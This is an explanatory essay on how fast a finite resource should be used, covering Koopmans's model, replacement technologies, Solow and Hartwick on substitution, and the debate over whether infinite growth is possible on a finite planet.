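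On a survival-first view, only a path's length matters, so a thousand years at subsistence ranks first and the 145-year path last. The everyday argument for slow use assumes this ranking. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) argued that the physical processes of life are neither good nor bad in themselves, and he could not see it as an ultimate end that they should continue "for a longer rather than a shorter period". He held that the quality of conscious life is what matters.

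Sidgwick made a similar objection to Leslie Stephen, who had proposed judging conduct by whether it helped preserve society. Sidgwick agreed that preservation was morality's most indispensable task, and perhaps almost its only task when communities struggled to live at all. But he did not think people should be satisfied with "the mere securing of existence for humanity" when they could also make that existence more desirable.

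Someone can value both survival for its own sake and well-being by giving every year of human existence a fixed value and adding people's well-being to it. If that value is 5 a year in the example, the best rate is about 1.01 units and the community survives for about 990 years. The calculation is the same as if life at subsistence were worth 5, but the reason is different, because someone could think that a life of near-starvation is worth nothing to those who live it and still want humanity to continue.

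### When population is also a choice

Koopmans's theorem assumes a constant population while the resource lasts. In *Exhaustible Resources* (1977), Lane lets a planner choose population and the rate of depletion together. As in Koopmans's model, people consume whatever they extract, and there is no capital. Swapan Dasgupta and Tapan Mitra published a paper in 1982 on the problems of forming such population policies when resources run out.

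One problem is that maximising total well-being may not determine how many people should live at a time. Suppose each person needs 1 unit a year to survive and has a well-being of √(c − 1) when given c units. The greatest total again comes from giving each person 2 units a year. The resource then supports the same number of person-years whatever the population size, so one person at a time for 500 years, ten people for 50 and a hundred for 5 all give a total of 500.

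Discounting favors plans that use the resource sooner. At 1% a year, the plan for one person at a time is worth about 99, the plan for ten people about 393, and the plan for a hundred about 488. The best plan would have as many people as possible alive immediately and let the resource run out almost at once. A usable model therefore needs a limit on how quickly the population can grow, or a penalty for a large population.

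Koopmans contrasted two ways of judging such plans. One multiplies average well-being at each date by the number of people alive. The other adds up average well-being at each date, regardless of population. In the example, both plans give each person 2 units a year, but the second method gives a score of 50 to a population of ten for 50 years and 500 to a population of one for 500 years. It therefore favours the smallest population that can keep itself going.

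The economists Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz defended giving larger populations more weight by imagining two islands under one government. If the government gave each island's average the same weight, it would discriminate against people on the more crowded island. Koopmans found this convincing for people who already exist, but thought future people were a different case because a society can influence how many are born. He expected that giving larger populations more weight would generally lead to more people with less each, and asked, "Why more people at the expense of each of them?" He thought it enough to limit births so that generations could live well indefinitely. But no finite stock of an essential resource can support endless generations, however small each one is.

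In models without a finite resource, a planner who gives more weight to the number of people usually wants a larger population now. Lawson and Spears show in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints* that a finite resource can reverse this if the discount rate is low enough, because a larger population now would leave less of the resource for later people, whom the planner counts almost equally. In a numerical illustration based on climate change, they find that under plausible assumptions the resource constraint can alter both the size and the direction of the best population policy.

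## When a finite resource can be used to replace itself

Koopmans's planner could only divide a stock among years, because people consumed whatever they extracted. Real societies also use resources to make things that last. They have burned coal to make steel for hydroelectric dams, and they burn coal and gas to make solar panels. If people can use part of a stock to make something that replaces it, using as little as possible each year may not let them survive longest.

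### Building a replacement in time

Suppose a community has 1,000 units of an essential fuel and needs 10 units a year to survive. If it uses the fuel only to meet this need, it can survive for 100 years. Its engineers also know how to build a solar plant that would supply 10 units a year indefinitely, after allowing for its own upkeep. Building the plant would take 200 units of fuel and 30 years.

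People also need 300 units to live on while they build, so they must have 500 units left when they start. At 10 units a year, they will have used the other 500 after 50 years. If they start later than that, the fuel will run out before they finish.

If they start at once and spread the fuel needed for the replacement evenly over 30 years, they use about 16.7 units a year instead of 10. They finish in year 30 with 500 units left and no longer need the fuel, while a community that only economises dies out in year 100. Yet they look reckless by the usual measure, because the static lifetime at 16.7 units a year is only 60 years.

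Slower use still helps because it postpones the deadline. A community that uses 20 units a year until it starts building, and 10 a year after that, has to start by year 25. If it keeps using 20 units a year during construction, it needs 800 units left when it starts, so it has to start by year 10.

The community can use at most 700 units of fuel to build the plant. If the plant requires 900, the community cannot finish it even by starting at once, and would be worse off for trying. If it used 30 units a year for construction and 10 for living, it would run out of fuel after 25 years with five-sixths of the plant built.

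Now suppose that building the plant takes 200 units and that it may not work. If the community starts at once and the plant fails in year 30, the remaining 500 units will keep people alive for another 50 years, so they will survive for 80 years instead of 100. Those 500 units are also exactly enough for a second attempt. If each attempt has an even chance of success, independent of the other, starting at once gives the community a 75% chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with 50% if it waits until year 50. The best reason to wait would be that the engineers expect to have a better design by then.

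Whether the plan works can depend on how much it takes to replace the plant. If each plant lasts 40 years and its successor takes another 200 units to build, the community has to set aside 5 units a year, so the plant has to produce 15 a year to leave 10 to live on. If it produced only 10, the community would be 5 units short every year, and the remaining 500 units of fuel would cover the gap for only a century. In the 1970s, Georgescu-Roegen doubted that solar collectors could supply enough energy to make their own replacements. Solar panels now typically produce as much energy as it took to make them within a year or two, and they last 25 years or more.

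### A substitute that may arrive at any time

Often nobody knows when a substitute will be available, and in Dasgupta and Heal's 1974 model this uncertainty can act like a higher discount rate. *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1981) studies a resource that costs nothing to extract and a perfect substitute that costs a known amount to produce.

The analysis begins with a substitute whose date of invention everyone knows. If the stock of the resource is large, the substitute may be invented before people need it. They then wait to produce it until they have used up the free resource, because each year of waiting saves them the cost of production. This is close to Zeckhauser's advice to eat the manna first. If the stock is small, people make it last until the substitute appears.

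Uncertainty about when a substitute will arrive seems to give people a reason to save more of the resource, in case the substitute comes late, but also a reason to use it sooner, in case the stock loses its value. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that uncertainty speeds up early use if the stock is small and slows it down if the stock is large, a result they called "somewhat counter-intuitive". A rough explanation is that people with a large stock had no reason to fear running out before the substitute arrived when they knew the date, so uncertainty mainly adds the risk that it will come late. People with a small stock were already stretching it over a long wait, and uncertainty gives them a chance that the substitute will come sooner.

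The result for small stocks holds only if demand still responds to price when the price is high. Demand for an essential resource may not, because people close to subsistence will buy nearly the same amount at any price. For them, a small stock and an uncertain date could well be a reason to save.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that when the arrival date of a substitute is uncertain, planners cannot safely use the average date instead. Suppose a substitute will arrive in either year 20 or year 100, with equal chances. A community with 1,000 units of fuel that planned for the average date, year 60, could use 16.7 units a year. It would then have an even chance of going 40 years without fuel.

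In sixteenth-century England, people cut down much of the forest and then turned to coal. The usual explanation is that the shortage of timber raised its price, which encouraged better ways of mining coal. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model suggests that better mining, or the expectation of it, may have come first. Once landowners expected cheap coal, they had less reason to preserve forests as a lasting source of fuel and could cut them down as if they were working a mine. Timber becomes scarce before coal takes over in both accounts, so the order of events does not prove that the shortage led to better mining.

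In this model, research continues without using any of the resource. The community in the solar plant example, however, must use some of its stock to get a substitute, so if it limits its use too strictly, it may never get one.

### Replacing a resource with machines

A society may be able to replace a resource without one large project. For example, a factory with a better furnace makes the same goods with less fuel. Solow, Stiglitz, and Dasgupta and Heal asked whether an economy could keep consumption up forever by adding machines as its resource dwindled. Their papers appeared in 1974, in the same issue of the *Review of Economic Studies* as Koopmans's theorem.

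Solow wanted to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible, which in his model means giving every generation the same consumption. He used the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is proportional to kᵃrᵇ, where k is the number of machines and r is the amount of the resource used in a year. If a is 0.4, 1% more machines raise output by about 0.4%, and b measures the effect of the resource in the same way. Output is zero if none of the resource is used, but enough machines can make up for any smaller reduction in its use.

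*Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* (Mitra, Asheim and colleagues, 2012) gives Solow's result that an economy can sustain some positive level of consumption forever if a is greater than b, but not if a is smaller than b. The result assumes technology does not improve and machines never wear out.

To see why, suppose an economy has 1,000 units of the resource and 100 machines. It uses 10 units of the resource in the first year to produce 10 units of goods. People consume 8 of these and turn the other 2 into new machines, so after t years there are 100 + 2t machines. To keep output at 10, the economy then needs 10(1 + 0.02t)^(−a/b) units of the resource a year. If a/b is greater than 1, annual use falls so fast that total use over all time is finite.

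| a | b | Resource use in year 50 | Resource use in year 150 | How long 1,000 units last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Forever, with 500 units left over |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | About 319 years |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 5 | 150 years |
| Machines cannot replace the resource | | 10 | None left | 100 years |

When a is 0.4, the economy never uses half of its stock, so it could consume more than 8 units of goods a year. If it planned to use all 1,000 units of the resource, it could consume about 9.5 units of goods a year forever. It would start by using about 24 units of the resource a year, which gives a static lifetime of only 42 years.

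In Solow's economy, people can maintain the same standard of living as their use of the resource shrinks toward zero, because each new machine reduces how much of it they need.

Dasgupta and Heal found that a planner who discounts later well-being at a constant rate eventually lets consumption fall toward zero, even if the economy could sustain it. In the example, an extra machine adds 4% of its cost to yearly output at the start but only 1% after 150 years, because each machine has less of the resource to work with. A planner who discounts at 3% would want to stop adding machines long before then.

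### How easily machines can replace the resource

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. If the price of oil rises by 1% relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 1% more machines per barrel, the elasticity is 1. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, it is always 1.

If the elasticity stays above 1, people can produce goods without any of the resource, so it is not essential and they can survive running out of it. If the elasticity stays below 1, each unit of the resource can produce only a limited amount of goods, however many machines there are. If that limit is 3 units of goods, a stock of 1,000 units of the resource can produce at most 3,000 units of goods, which would last 300 years at 10 a year.

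Solow ruled out the other cases for these reasons and concluded, as Mitra and colleagues quote him, "So only the Cobb-Douglas remains." He chose the formula because it leaves the answer open. That is a good reason for a theorist to study it, but it isn't evidence that real machines and resources follow it. If the elasticity stayed even slightly below 1, consumption could not continue forever without technical progress.

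In 1979, Dasgupta and Heal studied cases in which the elasticity changes as the resource becomes scarce. The result depends on how the elasticity behaves as the amount of the resource per machine approaches zero. Measurements of present-day factories cannot establish this, because a firm may find it easy to save the first half of its fuel and almost impossible to save the last tenth, or it may switch to a process that needs no fuel.

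As population rose, landowners' share of income fell from as much as half to a much smaller part. If machines and labour were poor substitutes for land, that share should have grown, so its fall is some indirect evidence that they can substitute for land. But this does not prove that machines can replace natural resources in general. Farmers got more from each hectare partly by using fertiliser made from natural gas, and so replaced land with another finite resource.

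### Technical progress

In his 1974 paper, Stiglitz asked whether nineteenth-century predictions of doom were wrong only about the date. He identified three forces that work against the limits on natural resources: technical change, the replacement of resources by machines, and returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output.

Technical change can help even when machines are poor substitutes. Suppose engineers make each unit of fuel do 1% more work every year. The community that made its 1,000 units last forever by cutting its use by 1% a year would then get as much work from its fuel as before. If efficiency improved by only 0.5% a year, the community could not make the stock last without living worse.

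Groth and Schou (2002) point out that Stiglitz's model relies on exogenous technical progress to generate growth, meaning that progress arrives at a rate the economist assumes, without anyone in the model devoting resources to it. The model therefore shows how much progress an economy would need, but not whether people can keep achieving it. That may be impossible for any process with a physical minimum. Melting a kilogram of aluminium, for example, takes at least a certain amount of heat, so efficiency in that task cannot rise by 1% a year forever.

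### Hartwick's rule

*Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (Hartwick, 1977) gives a simple rule for how much a society has to invest. The society invests exactly the rents from its resource and consumes everything else. Rent here means the value of the extracted resource minus the cost of extracting it. If a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to extract, the society should put $50 into machines or other lasting capital.

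In a 1976 version of the paper, Hartwick showed that consumption per person then stays constant, provided the economy uses its resource efficiently. The economy in the table above follows this rule. Because b is 0.2 and extraction costs nothing, resource rents are a fifth of output, or 2 units of goods a year, which people turn into machines.

The rule allows a generation to use up part of a finite stock without making later generations poorer, as long as it leaves them something equally productive. *Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity* (Hartwick, 1978) extended the rule to forests, fish and other stocks that grow back. Under this version, a country that cuts more timber than its forests regrow should invest the value of the excess.

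Mitra and colleagues explain that, of all the ways to maintain a given level of consumption, following Hartwick's rule adds the most machines per unit of the resource used. If a society cannot maintain its consumption forever by following the rule, it cannot do so by any other method. But following the rule does not guarantee survival. When a and b are both 0.2 in the table, people invest the amount the rule requires every year for 319 years and then run out. Hamilton (1995) found that the rule fails to keep consumption constant when machines are poor substitutes for the resource.

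Wear and tear is also a serious problem. Hartwick assumed that machines do not depreciate. If 2% of the machines in the example wear out each year, the 2 new machines only replace the 2 that wear out. The number of machines stays at 100, resource use stays at 10, and the stock runs out after 100 years, as it would if machines could not replace the resource. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) identified steady decay of machines as a threat to Solow's result. To overcome it, an economy needs technical progress or some other source of growth in output.

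In *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (2004), Arrow and his colleagues counted manufactured capital, human capital, natural capital and knowledge as parts of a society's "productive base". By that standard, a country could follow the spirit of Hartwick's rule by spending oil revenue on schools or research.

Norway puts much of its oil revenue into a fund that owns foreign shares and bonds. A single country can protect itself this way even if machines are poor substitutes for oil, because it can use its foreign income to import whatever oil remains. This does not work for the world as a whole, which has no one to import oil from.

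### The dispute over substitution

Georgescu-Roegen objected that machines also use up resources. He based this objection on a distinction between the materials used in production and the agents, such as workers and machines, that transform them. Better agents can waste less material, but they cannot create the material they work on. A carpenter with a better saw can get more planks from a log, but still needs wood to make a table.

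Daly repeated the criticism in 1997, in a special issue of *Ecological Economics* on his former teacher, Georgescu-Roegen. He compared Solow's production function to a recipe for making a cake with only a cook and a kitchen. To make a bigger cake, the cook would just stir faster in a bigger bowl. In the issue's editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, Costanza (1997) called Daly's article "almost a direct challenge" to Solow and Stiglitz and a good opportunity for them to respond. Solow (1997), in *Reply*, and Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, each answered in two pages.

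Stiglitz said the models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years. Economists write them as if they continued to infinity, he said, but "no one takes these limits seriously". Over that period, he argued, capital can replace natural resources even though it uses resources itself. People can make more precise machines from abundant materials and use them to waste less of the scarce ones. Soda cans contained far less aluminium than a few years earlier, and a pocket calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced many pounds of calculating machinery. He also measured output by the value of the services it provides, so a lighter can that holds the same drink counts as the same output.

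Solow's model already includes the resources that capital uses, so pointing out that capital uses resources does not by itself refute it. His economy makes machines from the same output that people consume, and producing that output takes some of the resource. In the example, a fifth of each year's resource use goes into machines. The difficulty is that the amount needed for each new machine keeps falling toward zero. It is 1 unit at the start and only about 0.06 after 150 years.

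Suppose instead that a machine must contain at least 0.5 units. Building 2 a year then takes at least 1 unit a year, so a stock of 1,000 units cannot last more than 1,000 years. If people stop building machines, their resource use stops falling and the stock still runs out eventually. With such a minimum, people cannot consume a finite stock forever unless they can recover the material, but the stock can still last much longer than the original 100 years.

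So Daly's objection is strong against substitution continuing forever, but much weaker against it continuing for Stiglitz's 60 years. Nobody can work out from thermodynamics alone how close the soda can is to its minimum weight. But 60 years of successful substitution would not show that it could continue for a thousand. Quentin Couix's history of the dispute, *Natural resources in the theory of production* (2019), concludes that neither side definitively proved its claim. Couix traces Solow and Stiglitz's position to the assumptions in their models, and Georgescu-Roegen's to his insistence that economics be consistent with other sciences.

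The solar plant largely avoids this dispute because it takes energy from a flow instead of a stock. People do not have to make goods from less and less energy, or assume that machines can replace energy itself. The plant's materials still wear out, so its builders have to recover them or find others.

### When slower use is still better

The possibility of a replacement weakens the general argument for using as little as possible. It leaves several more specific reasons to slow down.

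Sudden exhaustion usually does more damage than gradual decline. Suppose a town gets 8 units of energy a year from a dam and has 100 units of oil. If it uses 20 units of energy a year in total, the oil runs out after a little over eight years, and its energy supply drops by 60% at once. If it starts at 20 units a year and steadily reduces its use to 8, the oil lasts nearly 17 years. Many households would replace their furnaces in that time anyway, and could buy ones that need less fuel. If the oil ran out suddenly, they would all have to replace their furnaces in the same winter, with less energy available to make new ones.

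But if the town starts cutting back early, it gives up oil that might help people learn to use energy more efficiently, find other sources or prepare for the day the oil runs out. Whether they should use more or less therefore depends partly on what they do with the extra energy. It may be worth burning oil quickly to build a second dam, but heating empty rooms with it only brings the shortage closer.

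Uncertainty about the size of the stock can favour slower use when a community has to build a replacement, although it favoured faster use in one of Emmerling's examples. If the builders of the solar plant believe they have 1,000 units, they will think they can start as late as year 50. If they really have 800, they have to start by year 30, and if they have 600, by year 10. Builders who plan to start at the last moment will discover the mistake too late.

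They can protect themselves by starting early, using less until they start, or both. Using less also gives geologists more time to measure the stock before the community has burned the 500 units it can spare. Georgescu-Roegen similarly recommended that people facing an unknown future try to minimise later regrets, and so deplete fossil fuels slowly enough to support the search for other energy sources. Slower use here saves fuel for building a replacement, which is a different purpose from the one in his argument about the Cadillac.

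Pollution is another reason to care about the rate of use. Suppose a river can break down 5 tonnes of a factory's waste a year. If the factory releases 10 tonnes a year for ten years, 50 tonnes are left in the water. If it releases the same total over twenty years, at 5 tonnes a year, none is left. In this example, slower use can prevent all the lasting damage, even if people eventually use the whole stock.

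Carbon dioxide is different because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Mitra and colleagues note that, in the very long run, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb it without serious climate change is itself an exhaustible stock. Burning the same coal over two centuries instead of one gives people more time to adapt and natural processes more time to absorb some of the gas, but most of the long-run warming still happens. People can avoid that warming only by leaving some of the coal in the ground permanently. If the world had more coal than the atmosphere could safely take, it would reach the atmosphere's limit before it ran out of coal.

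The last reason concerns recovery from a disaster. Early industrial miners could dig shallow coal with picks, but many of today's oil wells require drilling ships, computers and special steels. Survivors of a war or epidemic that destroyed modern industry might be unable to reach what remained. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that using up easily accessible fossil fuels could make it harder for survivors to industrialise again.

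A risk of extinction is a reason to use fuel sooner, but a risk of collapse can be a reason to save it, because any fuel the survivors can still reach may help them. A community that starts with 1,000 units and collapses after 60 years leaves its survivors 400 units if it used 10 a year, or 700 if it used 5.

This is mainly an argument for protecting particular deposits. Leaving a few shallow coal seams untouched could help survivors with hand tools a great deal, while halving the world's use of deep offshore oil would do little for them. The argument is also stronger for fuels than for metals. Ruined cities would contain steel and copper in a much purer form than most ores, but nobody can recover coal that has been burned.

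## Infinite, unbounded and exponential growth

Critics of capitalism often argue that "you cannot have infinite growth on a finite planet." Whether this is true depends on what "infinite growth" means, because people use the phrase for several different things, some of them impossible on a finite planet and others ordinary.

### Five kinds of growth

Let Q(t) be the size of some quantity in year t. The quantity might become infinite at some date. For example, 1,000/(1,000 − t) starts at 1 and stays small for centuries, but it rises past every number as t approaches 1,000.

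A quantity grows without bound if it eventually passes every finite level. A total that starts at zero and grows by one unit a year does this, even though it takes a million years to reach a million and is finite at every date.

A quantity can also grow forever and stay below a fixed limit. For example, 2 − 1/t, where t is the number of years, increases every year but never reaches 2. Similarly, the total fuel use of the community that cut its annual use by 1% a year kept rising forever but never reached the 1,000 units in its stock.

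Exponential growth that continues forever, such as 1.02ᵗ, is also unbounded. Exponential growth over a finite horizon follows the same formula but ends, here in year 50.

| Kind of growth | Formula | Year 1 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes infinite | 1,000/(1,000 − t) | 1.001 | 1.05 | 1.11 | Infinite |
| Unbounded | t | 1 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Forever, under a ceiling | 2 − 1/t | 1 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.999 |
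| Exponential forever | 1.02ᵗ | 1.02 | 2.7 | 7.2 | About 400 million |
| Exponential for 50 years | 1.02ᵗ until year 50 | 1.02 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In year 100, the quantity that will become infinite is the smallest of the five. Adding one unit a year stays ahead of 2% growth until about year 286. "Infinite" therefore doesn't imply "exponential". The reverse doesn't hold either, because 2% growth for 50 years multiplies a quantity by only 2.7, and even if the growth continues forever, the quantity is finite at every date.

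A finite planet rules out the first, second and fourth kinds for anything physical. It allows the other two if the ceiling is low enough. An engineer who removes half of an engine's remaining waste every year could in principle keep improving it forever. But this doesn't work for things that come in whole units. A population can't grow by a hundredth of a person, so if it kept growing forever, even by one person a century, it would eventually pass any limit.

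### A population that reaches infinity

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date to human population growth. *Doomsday*, their paper in *Science*, forecast that population would "approach infinity" on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

In von Foerster's formula, the percentage growth rate rises with the population, so that dN/dt = aN¹⁺ʳ, with r above zero. Teaching material from the Mathematical Association of America shows that any such equation makes N infinite at a finite date. In von Foerster's fit, r was close to 1, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With about 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the 67 years. By the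 end of 2025, the population would have been doubling every six months, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026).

Shendruk found that the formula matched the real population until the 1990s. The date passed uneventfully. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time had reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population.

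A formula that predicts infinity must fail before the predicted date, but it doesn't show how much earlier or what will happen instead. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that a similar curve for economic output reaches infinity this century. He calls infinite growth "a mathematical abstraction" and takes the result to mean that the economy will grow very fast until it meets some limit.

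### "Not forever" and "not for long"

Critics of growth often go from saying that it can't continue forever to talking as if it had to stop soon. Monbiot (2014), in *The Impossibility of Growth*, borrows an example from the investor Jeremy Grantham. If the Egyptians' possessions had filled one cubic metre in 3030 BC and grown by 4.5% a year, after 3,000 years they would have filled 2.5 billion billion solar systems. Monbiot concludes that even without climate change or depletion, "the mathematics of compound growth make continuity impossible".

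The arithmetic is right, but almost all of the absurdity comes from the later centuries. After 100 years the Egyptians would have had 82 cubic metres. They would have needed about 336 years to match the volume of the Great Pyramid and about 1,100 to match the earth. The example proves that 4.5% growth can't last for 3,000 years, but judging how close today's economy is to a limit requires evidence about particular resources. Monbiot gives some, including a 180% rise in iron ore production in ten years, but that evidence would matter just as much without the Egyptian example.

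He also cites the philosopher Michael Rowan's calculation that, if the economy grows by 3.1% a year, cutting raw material use by 90% delays the inevitable by "just 75 years", which is how long a quantity growing at that rate takes to increase tenfold. But if the limit were 50 years away, the cut would move it to 125 years away, so the calculation does little to support Monbiot's claim that efficiency "solves nothing".

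In The Independent's *Sir David Attenborough*, Attenborough said that population couldn't keep increasing at its current rate forever because "you can't put infinity into something that is finite", and that if people did nothing about it, "we will starve". He was right that growth can't continue at that rate forever, but it can also stop because people have fewer children. Attenborough himself said that birth rates fall wherever women have the vote, education and medical care. *On Exponential Growth and Mathematical Purity* (2003), a reply to the physicist Albert Bartlett in *Population & Environment*, pointed out that nobody was projecting exponential population growth for any nation any more.

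The physicist Tom Murphy mixed the two time scales when the BBC asked him whether the world could get richer forever. In Do the Math's *BBC Questions Indefinite Growth* (2015), he answered "Of course not" and then discussed the pressure that people put on resources at present population levels. That pressure matters over the next few decades, but an argument about whether growth can last forever would be just as good if the planet were nearly empty.

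It is also a mistake to reject exponential formulas altogether, because one that fits for fifty years is a good model of those fifty years. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* makes this mistake when it calls them "always the wrong model" for growth on the grounds that no growth lasts forever.

### "Not infinite" and "safe"

Defenders of growth often reply that nobody needs it to be infinite. This is true, since a company's five-year plan or a government's thirty-year budget needs exponential growth only over a finite period. But they are mistaken when they treat every finite period as safe. Growth of 2% a year multiplies a quantity by about 400 million over 1,000 years.

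*Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, a New Atlantis essay on the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil's book *Growth*, opens by joking that the death of the sun in five billion years will finally prove environmentalists right that endless growth is impossible. Steady percentage growth would have to end far sooner. Karnofsky calculates that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Unless each atom could support several economies the size of today's, 2% growth would have to end within 8,200 years, about 1/600,000 of the time the sun has left. The essay's own forecast doesn't depend on such sustained growth, since it expects growth in rich countries to keep slowing.

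In *The State of Humanity* (1995), the economist Julian Simon wrote that people already had the technology to support "an ever-growing population for the next 7 billion years", and could go on increasing their numbers "forever". Bartlett (1996), in *The New Flat Earth Society*, reports that Simon later said he had meant 7 million years. Bartlett calculated that 1% annual growth over 7 million years would turn the 5.7 billion people of 1995 into about 2.3 × 10³⁰⁴¹⁰. They would outnumber the atoms in the known universe, which he put at 3 × 10⁸⁵, after 17,000 years.

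Bartlett chose the 1% growth rate, however. Simon had written only "ever-growing", which could also describe a population that added one person a year and reached just 12.7 billion after the original 7 billion years. Few readers can have taken him to mean growth that slow, when the world was adding about 90 million people a year. Bartlett also calculated the fastest steady growth that would keep people from outnumbering atoms within 7 million years, which was 0.0025% a year, or about 142,000 extra people in the first year. So Simon's long period of growth is possible only if growth slows almost to nothing, and his "forever" is impossible at any growth rate if the available space is finite.

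Other defenders accept the word "infinite". The Adam Smith Institute's *Of course you can have infinite growth on a finite planet* argues that GDP measures value instead of materials, so a shortage of atoms can't limit it. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out other limits. Patrick Carroll of the Foundation for Economic Education says, more cautiously, that growth in value can be "practically infinite" because people can arrange atoms in so many ways.

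But a practically infinite number is still finite, and exponential growth can reach very large numbers surprisingly quickly. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, far more than anyone could ever deal, and 2% annual growth multiplies a quantity by that much in about 7,900 years. The earth's atoms have vastly more possible arrangements than a pack of cards, but people would have no use for most of them. C4SS's *Misunderstanding “Infinite Growth”*, an anarchist reply to Carroll, argues that the two sides talk past each other because they disagree on what "growth" means, and that Carroll only moves the ambiguity to the word "value".

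### How people misjudge exponential growth

Bartlett opened a lecture he gave about 1,500 times by calling "our inability to understand the exponential function" humanity's greatest shortcoming. He repeats the line in *The Essential Exponential!*, the book that grew out of the lecture.

, the book that grew out of the lecture.

Researchers have studied a narrower version of this failing since the 1970s under the name exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes Stango and Zinman's definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show it.

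Someone who treats 2% annual growth as linear adds 2% of the starting amount each year, so they expect the quantity to double in 50 years and triple in 100. It actually grows by factors of 2.7 and 7.2. Over 1,000 years, they expect a factor of 21 instead of 400 million. The error is modest over a working life but becomes enormous over the horizons Simon had in mind.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

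People underestimate exponential growth even when they know about this bias. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which over 80% of the people predicting case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Participants did better when given doubling times instead of daily growth rates, so "doubles every 35 years" may be a better warning than "grows by 2% a year". *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports that showing people past cases as plain numbers instead of a graph also reduced the bias.

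These experiments used quantities that doubled within days or weeks, and nobody knows how well the results apply to slow growth over centuries. The results also fit the defenders' mistake better than the critics', since a person who underestimates exponential growth should expect limits to be further away than they are. *Exponentials vs the Universe*, an essay by a self-described techno-optimist, suggests that people also underestimate the size of the universe, and that the two biases cancel out. The essay offers no experimental evidence for the second bias, and there is no particular reason to expect the two to be the same size.

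### A true version of the sentence

Murphy limits the claim sensibly in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, where he writes that few people would dispute it "in physical terms". With that restriction, and with "infinite" replaced by the kind of growth that people usually mean, the sentence becomes:

*On a finite planet, nothing physical can grow by a constant percentage forever.*

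This holds for every growth rate above zero. A quantity growing 0.01% a year doubles about every 6,900 years, and a finite planet has room for only a limited number of doublings. Smil adds that faster growth ends sooner. That is true of two quantities that start at the same size and face the same limit, but it may not be true otherwise, since a small quantity growing quickly may have much further to go than a large one growing slowly.

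The reworded sentence rules out any plan that needs physical use to rise by 2% a year forever. It doesn't establish when growth must stop, which depends on the limit and the quantity's current size. It also leaves open whether growth will slow gently or end in a collapse, and whether GDP has to stop growing when material use does.

Leaving the planet, which Smith says is the usual answer from defenders of growth, might allow unbounded growth, at least for a very long time, but not unending exponential growth. If nobody can travel faster than light, the volume of space that people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. That volume rises by about 3% in year 100 but only 0.3% in year 1,000, so resource use that grew by 2% a year would overtake it. *Exponentials vs the Universe* uses the same kind of entropy budget that Lozada described to calculate that 2% annual growth would use up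 the solar system's share in about 4,000 years and the whole galaxy's in about 7,000. Use could keep rising after that as people reached new stars, but no longer exponentially.

### Whether the sentence is a tautology

The New Atlantis calls the impossibility of endless growth on a finite planet "little more than a tautology", true because of what "endless" and "finite" mean, and "not terribly useful" for working out what will happen before the end. The second complaint is fair, since knowing that growth must end doesn't help anyone work out whether copper will be scarce in 2060.

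The first complaint is only partly right. If "endless growth" means physical growth without bound, the sentence is true by definition. If it means growth that never stops, the sentence is false, because a quantity can rise forever without ever passing a fixed limit. If it means growth in GDP, we can't tell from definitions alone whether the sentence is true.

Pointing out that infinite growth is impossible with finite resources can expose the flaw in a plan with no end date, even where the point is a tautology. For example, a chain letter might promise money to everyone who recruits two more people. By the thirty-third round it needs 8.6 billion new recruits, more than the number of people alive. "There are only so many people" is an obvious remark, but it is enough to show that the promise can't hold for everyone, even without a forecast of when the letter will fail.

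Bartlett thought the economy rested on a promise of this kind, and called endless steady growth its "centerpiece". He quoted the banker Felix Rohatyn, who wrote in 1996 that growth of 3% to 3.5% a year was "an economic and social necessity". Rohatyn was presumably thinking of the next few years. But if 3% growth is necessary every year, it will still be necessary in a thousand years, when output would have to be about 7 trillion times as large. It is reasonable to ask when the necessity ends, and a government that wants 3% growth only for the next two decades can easily answer.

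Exponential growth can leave little time between the first visible sign of a limit and the limit itself, which is a reason to ask about limits early. *The Limits to Growth* illustrates this with a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The lily covers less than 2% of the pond on day 24 and half of it on day 29, which is when its owner plans to cut it back. Unlike the owner, who knows the size of the pond and the doubling time, people who argue about oil or copper usually disagree about the equivalent figures.

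## How long exponential use of a finite stock can last

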